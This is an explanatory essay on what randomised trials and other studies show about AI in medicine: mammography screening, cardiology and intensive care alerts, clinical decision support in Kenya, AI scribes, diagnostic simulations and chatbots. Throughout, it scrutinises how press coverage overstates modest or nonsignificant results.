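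The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so the AI method would pass if the whole confidence interval for that ratio lay below 1.20. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1.00. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

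The two groups were almost equal in size, so if AI made no difference, each of the 175 interval cancers was about as likely to occur in one group as in the other. Chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as 82 to 93 more than four times in ten. To have a good chance of confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 600,000 women per group by the usual sample-size formula, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

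The Lancet's press release, which ecancer republished as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), said that AI-supported mammography reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after a screening by 12%. It gave the rates and counts but left out the confidence interval and the word "non-inferior". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* then reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". Transpara's maker also promoted the 12% figure, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*. However, an expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* called the reduction nonsignificant, though it still considered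 the trial a milestone.

The press release also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven. But the differences were in the same direction for invasive, large and aggressive cancers. The trial did not establish a real reduction, though a modest one is quite plausible and may even be more likely than not.

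### Would the extra cancers have done any harm?

During screening and the following two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so any of the 65 extra cancers that are not due to chance must have counterparts in the comparison group that nobody has found yet.

Some of those hidden tumours will grow, and the women with them will be treated later than they would have been with AI. Others would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer of that kind is called *overdiagnosis*, and it may lead to surgery and radiotherapy that the woman didn't need. Researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of tumour from two years of follow-up.

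The trial's sensitivity figures do not settle the question either. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 of 431).

The tumours give mixed evidence. Most of the additional cancers found with AI were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind early detection aims to find. Radiologists with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without it. Hernström and colleagues stress that they saw no increase in low-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade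 I, the least aggressive grade.

Researchers disagree widely about how common overdiagnosis is, even in ordinary screening. A British review estimated that 19% of the breast cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening would never have caused a problem, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a later estimate of 3.7% of the cancers that screening detects. A critic in the New Statesman (2025) argued that the £11 million Britain was spending on AI in breast screening might be better spent using AI to recognise tumours that don't need treatment.

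The next screening rounds could help answer this. If AI only found cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time, and the two groups' totals should become equal. If the gap remains, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. But many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI, according to Lund University. Once AI reads the comparison group's mammograms as well, it will find any harmless tumours there too, so the totals could become equal even if some of the extra cancers were harmless.

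The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, so claims that the system saves lives go beyond the evidence. A health service short of radiologists still has good reason to adopt a system like MASAI's, because it nearly halves the reading without letting interval cancers rise by more than the margin.

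### Trials in heart disease and intensive care

Heart medicine has many more trials, but most measure something further from the patient's health than MASAI did. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials with about 1.7 million patients. Researchers reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 22 of them (71%). That count is slightly high because it includes two trials listed in the review's own table as showing non-inferiority.

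Most of these primary outcomes were process measures. Six trials timed a procedure, and AI made it faster in all six. In a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients, AI that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) cut the time from arrival at hospital to the reopening of a blocked artery by 14 minutes. That matters a great deal because heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked. Saving seconds on an ultrasound image matters less, but both results count equally in the 71%.

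Only three of the 31 trials had what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical endpoint as the primary outcome: death, a new vascular event such as a stroke, or the return of an irregular heartbeat. AI did better in all three, which is encouraging. But the reviewers judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of all the trials followed patients for less than a year.

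The review pooled three trials of AI that reads heart or brain images and advises doctors. Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, happened to 3.2% of patients whose doctors had AI advice and 4.3% of those whose doctors didn't, or about 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients (risk ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96). Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as low because the trials may be biased and the interval is wide. The result also stops being statistically significant if any one trial is left out.

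That test slightly understates the strength of the result, because the reviewers' method gives very wide intervals when only two trials remain. The main problem is that one trial, of stroke patients in Chinese hospitals, supplied 93% of the participants. That trial alone found nearly the same reduction, with an interval from 7% to 42%. So there is decent evidence that one system helped stroke patients in one country, but very little about image-based AI for heart care in general.

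A British trial of AI stethoscopes shows that a tool can work without changing much. Researchers randomly assigned 205 general practices, with 1.55 million registered patients, either to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as before. The ratio of new heart failure diagnoses between the two groups was 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the practices with the stethoscopes diagnosed slightly less, if anything. The researchers' own institution, Imperial BRC, acknowledged in *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that overall diagnoses had not risen significantly.

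Yet Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reported that patients examined with the device were "twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure". Both results can be true, because the doubling concerns only patients on whom a doctor chose to use the device. Doctors presumably chose people they were already worried about, so randomisation does not protect that comparison from selection bias. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* counts 701,933 people at the practices that received the stethoscopes, and the reported 12,725 patients are fewer than 2% of them. A health service deciding whether to buy thousands of the devices needs the result for whole practices, which includes doctors who don't use them.

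In intensive care too, AI and other computerised advice have improved the process of care more often than they have reduced deaths. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) found ten randomised trials with roughly 100,000 patients, five testing AI and five testing other computerised advice. In eight trials, at least one process measure improved, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. Deaths fell in two trials, one testing a model that predicts sepsis and the other testing an early-warning system based on machine learning.

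### An alert that reduced deaths

The best single piece of evidence that predictive AI can save lives comes from two hospitals in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that estimates from an electrocardiogram how likely a patient is to die soon, and warns the patient's doctor when the risk is high. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, and the patients were randomly assigned to have their doctor receive the AI report or not.

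Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died over the period, was 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99. At face value, the hospitals prevented one death for every 143 patients in the alert group. Death was the primary outcome, and knowing which group a patient was in could not bias how it was judged. The same doctors treated patients in both groups. If the alerts influenced how they treated the comparison group, that would have made the difference look smaller.

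Nearly all the benefit was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, puts it at 7 fewer deaths per 100 such patients. They made up about a tenth of all patients, so their lower death rate accounts for the entire overall difference of 0.7 percentage points. This pattern would be expected if the warnings prevented deaths, since doctors received no warnings about the other patients.

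It is less clear how the warnings helped. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about a third of the 7-point drop in deaths. Topol notes that these patients died of many causes. Those in the alert group received more intensive care, so the program may have worked mainly by making doctors re-examine patients who were sicker than they had realised. If so, a hospital with no free intensive care beds might benefit much less.

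The Taiwanese result also calls for caution because its interval only just excludes no effect, and several of the authors could profit from sales of the program outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found no effect on deaths, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 and an interval from 0.84 to 1.17. But it tested a program for detecting hearts that pump weakly, and deaths were a secondary outcome, so the two results don't contradict each other. The Taiwanese trial needs to be repeated in another country by people with no stake in the program.

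### Sepsis, suicide and pancreatic cancer

Popular accounts of AI in medicine more often cite three American tools, and pollsters have also used claims about these tools as messages to the public. None of the three claims is based on a randomised trial.

Johns Hopkins University announced in 2022 that its AI system made patients about 20% less likely to die of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can shut down organs within hours. The figure comes from a study in *Nature Medicine* by Adams, Henry and colleagues, which covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The system had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die than the rest, after adjustment for recorded differences.

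Every patient in that comparison had the AI. The study compares fast responses with slow ones, and response speed depends on many things besides software. A clinician may respond quickly because the ward is well staffed or the case is obvious, and patients with obvious sepsis might do better or worse than others for that reason alone. The finding fits what doctors already believed, that early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many deaths installing the system would prevent.

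One sepsis model's record also doesn't carry over to another. Sánchez cites an outside test of a model that hospitals were already using. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

The suicide-risk tool is part of REACH VET, a programme the US Department of Veterans Affairs began in 2017. Each month a statistical model uses health records to identify the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. Staff then review these patients' care and contact them. A 2021 evaluation by McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* compared changes among flagged veterans with changes among similar veterans, including some just below the cut-off.

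Flagged veterans kept more appointments, and more of them had a written safety plan. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions, emergency visits and recorded suicide attempts. The study found no significant change in deaths, either from suicide or overall. Fewer recorded attempts would be a real benefit, and suicide is rare enough even in this group that the study could have missed a worthwhile reduction. But the tool has not been shown to prevent suicides.

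Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it, so news that Mayo Clinic's AI can detect it a year or more before diagnosis attracted wide attention. In one of the studies behind the claim, published in *Gastroenterology* in 2022, Mukherjee, Patra and colleagues used 155 stored scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 265 from people with a normal pancreas. The best model correctly classified about 95% of the first set and about 90% of the second.

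This is an impressive capability claim, because radiologists had seen nothing wrong on those early scans. But more than a third of the scans in the test came from people later diagnosed with cancer, and in ordinary practice almost none would. Suppose a health service ran the model on 100,000 people, 100 of whom had hidden pancreatic cancer. The model would find 95 of the cancers and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would have the disease. The other flagged people would face more scans, and some would have a needle biopsy of the pancreas.

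Even a correct early warning might not lengthen a patient's life. If a man would die of cancer in June 2030 regardless of treatment, finding it in June 2028 instead of June 2029 would double his recorded survival after diagnosis from one year to two, and he would know about the cancer for an extra year. Only comparing deaths among people screened with and without the tool could show whether it helps them live longer.

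### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

An AI tool could help doctors while they use it but make them worse at working without it. The evidence on this comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time, and randomised trials show that this helps doctors find adenomas in more patients. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients, in which doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In another, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Much of the gain in the first trial was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, most of which never become dangerous, and neither trial measured bowel cancers or deaths.

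In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive when it isn't there.

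Critics replied that AI was not the only thing that had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled after the tool arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months. In the study's favor, the date of the examination determined which colonoscopies used AI, so doctors could not reserve the easy patients for one method.

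The Polish study is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot rule out Osmani's point about workload. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal to investigate further. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have all of them work without it.

If the effect is real, how much it matters depends on how often doctors work without the AI. A hospital that always uses the AI would still benefit overall, since the gain with AI in the trials was 9 to 14 points and the loss without it was 6. The loss would affect patients whose doctor moves to a hospital without the tool, or who come in on a day when it is down.

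Radiologists' skill also matters while they are using AI. Sánchez cites experiments in which the accuracy of people reading scans fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In MASAI, radiologists were told to call back every woman in the program's highest risk category unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to overrule the program with keeping false alarms low. It depends on radiologists still being able to read a mammogram themselves.

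## Do chatbots and AI writing tools improve medical care?

Generative AI reached clinics later than scan-reading software, so researchers have run fewer trials of it. One of the best-studied tools is AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of affordable clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who treat people independently after three years of training and an internship. Researchers ran two large studies of AI Consult there in 2025, one straight after the other. The first found that clinicians made fewer errors with the tool, and the second tested whether patients did better.

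### AI Consult's first study

AI Consult runs in the background while an officer types up a visit. Each time the officer finishes a section, the program sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, along with instructions about Kenyan guidelines and local diseases. The reply appears as a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an officer named Vyonne Njeri said she would have sent home a baby boy with a stuffy nose, but she got a yellow alert with advice to check his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

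To find out how typical such cases are, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in a study of 39,849 visits. (The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives one group as 20,859 where the paper has 20,589, so the headline total probably comes from two swapped digits.)

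The error figures come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from these visits without knowing which officers had the AI. The physicians had high standards, since the published figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those treated without AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. That difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

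So most of the errors either did no harm that a patient would notice within a week or were faults in the notes. The physicians saw only the notes, and the AI led officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. An officer who told a mother when to bring her child back, but didn't type it, could have lost marks.

Patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure. Patients who the physicians judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the antibiotic they came for.

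OpenAI paid for the study and its staff helped analyse it. The company did disclose the result for patients in its announcement, and said Penda was already running a trial with PATH, a global health non-profit, to measure patient outcomes.

### The trial that followed

That trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two doctors from a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported case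 separately, without knowing whether the officer had used AI, and a third decided if the two could not agree. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), which makes the AI look slightly harmful. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which makes it look helpful. For an event this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a risk ratio.

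News reports of the trial reflected this, giving opposite impressions of whether treatment failures had gone up or down. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quoted failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in failures. Both said the difference was not significant.

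The likeliest explanation is that the two groups of patients went to different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because the patients are sicker or live in worse conditions, then the group with more patients at those clinics will have more failures whatever the AI does. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

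| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The AI prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. The adjustment in the Kenyan trial corrects for it by effectively comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between individual officers, so one officer's unlucky run of failures has less influence on the result.

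Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They report that the estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which can make the clinics look more alike than they are. The adjusted ratio is the better guide of the two, but it is less secure than a result that also appears in the raw counts, because it depends on the statistical model having allowed for the imbalance correctly.

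### "No significant difference" is not "no benefit"

The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and the interval just about rules out an effect that large. A modest benefit is still possible, but confirming it would have taken a far larger trial.

A modest effect could be worth having. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or one per 200. The language model cost 4 US cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in model fees (the surrounding software and support staff cost extra). A health service could reasonably keep using the tool on this evidence, especially since officers with AI also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, but the evidence does not justify telling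 the public that the tool makes patients healthier.

The trial did show better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating from the expert panel were about 1.7 times as great with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the researchers found little change in the particular decisions they checked. Among patients with a high fever, the decision about antibiotics was right for 42% of the AI group and 46% of the comparison group. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed real improvements, but they suggest that the AI may have improved officers' notes more than their decisions.

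The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified 72% of the time. Replacing GPT-4o, which is now old, with a newer model would therefore not fix the main problem, which is that officers often didn't follow the advice. In the first study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how they ranked against colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives to follow the advice.

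The timing may also have hidden some of the benefit. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in largely the same clinics. During the first study, officers with AI had learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of their visits that began with one fell from 45% to 35%. If the trial's statistician assigned officers afresh, many in the comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks using the tool and may have retained some of what they had learned.

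The researchers found no sign that the AI harmed anyone. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the comparison group. With so few events, the trial could not have detected a small increase in serious harm, so it does not show that the AI is safe.

### AI scribes save minutes

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects. American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on notes for every eight hours of patient care, so scribes could save them a lot of time.

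Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to neither. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% more than the group without a scribe (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7% more, with an interval from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase. Only Nabla's interval excludes zero, but both include a 5% saving, so the trial is not strong evidence that Nabla is the better product.

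The saving is less impressive in seconds. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users spent an average of 41 seconds less on each note than before the trial, but the comparison group also spent 18 seconds less. That leaves a saving of about 23 seconds per note, or under eight minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving may be larger in the visits where they use one. They also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

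Nabla's press release, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), gives the main result correctly and, like the researchers, calls the effects on burnout "potential". It reports a time saving of 9.5% but not that this came to 23 seconds, and it leaves out the confidence interval, the low use and the mistakes. Nabla also wrote that the 48,000 visits in the trial included the comparison group, but the two groups with AI account for that many alone, and UCLA Health counts 72,000 in all.

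A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, focused on clinicians' well-being. Its leader, Majid Afshar, said in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that AI scribes need clinical trials just as new drugs do. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how 66 clinicians got a scribe called Abridge in three waves, in random order, with those still waiting as the comparison group. The scribe's maker did not fund the trial. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The other primary outcome, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points, too little to pass the stricter statistical test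 the researchers had set because they had two primary outcomes.

The clinicians also spent about 20 minutes less on notes each day. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that they also worked 30 minutes less outside working hours. The 30-minute figure depends heavily on a few extreme days. When Afshar and Baumann left out the top 3% of observations, it fell to 11 minutes and was no longer significant.

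The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2026), was observational. It used difference-in-differences to compare 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe at five American academic health systems with 6,772 who didn't. The scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a cut of about 10%, and with one extra visit every two weeks. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who expected to benefit most probably signed up first, and the saving might be smaller for everyone else.

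*Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) overstated even this modest result, reporting the saving as 16 minutes per visit. Before they got the scribes, these clinicians spent about 160 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, so saving 16 minutes per visit would have eliminated all of that time in a day with ten visits.

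Users overestimate the time saved too. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at a single medical group. Software logs showed that doctors who used the scribe heavily saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Yet most doctors in the pilot said they saved hours a week just on work outside clinic time. The time savings reported for the NHS's pilot of Microsoft Copilot are also based on users' estimates.

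### Why clinicians feel better

Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the falls in burnout seen in earlier research. The UCLA results support her view, because doctors with DAX saved no measurable time but their burnout scores improved as much as those of doctors with Nabla. Perhaps clinicians find looking at a patient less tiring than typing while listening. Patients in Wisconsin told interviewers that their clinicians seemed more attentive.

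Another possibility is that clinicians who volunteer for a new tool, and know they have it, give more positive answers in surveys. No scribe trial can hide the tool from its users, so the results on exhaustion are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. Studies without a comparison group are weaker still. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reported that burnout among participating physicians dropped from 51% to 29%, but this only compares burnout before and after they used the tool. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised 160 clinicians, but only to the order in which they tried two products. Their trial can therefore show that one product saved three more minutes a day than the other, but not how much of the fall in burnout with both products was due to AI.

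The benefit also depends on what the scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes a small study in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes on the notes for an adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. But human scribes are expensive. After its trial, Wisconsin's health system expanded the AI scribe to more than 500 clinicians and cut the number who used remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say lowered costs by $4.4 million. This claim is unusual among those about AI and time because a hospital's savings are easier to verify than the time a doctor saves.

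None of these studies measured whether patients' health improved. The case for scribes rests on helping clinicians, and for that it is reasonably good.

### What simulated cases can show

The most impressive results for AI in medicine come from tests without real patients. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests to reach a diagnosis. General physicians worked through simulated cases in the same way. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

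This is strong evidence for a capability claim. Ordering tests one at a time is much closer to a doctor's work than answering multiple-choice questions. The emergency cases also partly address the objection that medical journals publish unusual cases few doctors ever see. The gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 on the ordinary cases, which is still very large.

However, the physicians' 36% is not the success rate of ordinary medicine, where a general physician with a baffling patient calls in specialists. Real doctors eventually solved the journal's cases, which is how the correct diagnoses are known. Simulated patients also don't forget symptoms, miss appointments or suffer complications from biopsies. The cases were chosen for their remarkable diagnoses, so they don't show how often the system would look for a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft titled its announcement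 *Building Medical Superintelligence*, but nobody can calculate from these scores how many patients would live longer if a hospital installed the system.

An earlier experiment suggests that much of the advantage can disappear once a doctor is involved. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them, much as Penda's officers often did with the red alerts.

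### When patients ask the chatbot themselves

Patients seem to have the same difficulty. The study by Bean and colleagues that Reiter cites, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, was a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. They read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

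When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases. They did no better than the comparison group at this or at deciding what to do. Some left out important details, and some got several suggestions from the chatbot and picked the wrong one.

The participants were imagining their symptoms. People in real pain might describe theirs more carefully, or less carefully if they are frightened. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Most of the failure came from the conversations rather than the models' medical knowledge, so a newer chatbot that asks better follow-up questions could do much better, but the trial would have to be repeated to find out.

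Chatbots may be more useful when a clinic builds them into its routine. In another 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine*, Tao and colleagues had patients in China talk to a chatbot before they saw a specialist, who then received a summary. The trial had about 2,000 patients, and consultations took 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. Consultation length is a process measure, and whether the reduction is good depends on what the specialists did with the time saved.

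The best-known trial for mental health tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on the older open models Falcon and Llama 2 and trained on example therapy conversations written for the purpose. Heinz and colleagues, writing in *NEJM AI* in 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Dartmouth announced that symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many then improve anyway.

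The remaining 3.7 points, on a 27-point scale, would still be a worthwhile benefit. Part of it may be due to the waiting list, since people who expect treatment may put off other ways of getting better. The trial also doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot can treat depression, because Therabot's makers designed it for therapy, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk.

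Evidence on general-purpose chatbots is less encouraging and less clear. Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, every day for four weeks in 2025. They randomised whether participants typed or spoke to it and what kind of conversation they had, but everyone used it, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Those who spent the most time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking.

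## What has AI added to science, and how does it reach the public?

A scientific result usually reaches the public in four steps. Somebody discovers something, other people check it, a company or laboratory develops it into a product or treatment, and people use it. AI can speed up any of these steps, but a gain at one doesn't guarantee a gain at the next.

Fields also differ in how soon anyone can tell whether the AI was right. A computer can check a mathematical proof soon after it is written, and forecasters can see within days whether a storm forecast was right. Nobody knows whether a drug works until patients have taken it, often years after its discovery.

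| Field | What AI produces | What shows it is right | What the public still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proofs | A computer checks every step | A use for the theorem |
| Protein biology | Predicted shapes of proteins | Laboratory measurements of the same proteins | Research linking the protein to a disease, then a treatment |
| Materials | Predicted crystals | A chemist makes and measures the crystal | A useful property and an affordable way to manufacture it |
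| Drugs | Candidate molecules | Trials in patients | Approval, supply and someone to pay |

### Proofs of famous conjectures

AI's contribution is most certain in mathematics. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, Fortune reported. By December such results were almost routine. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

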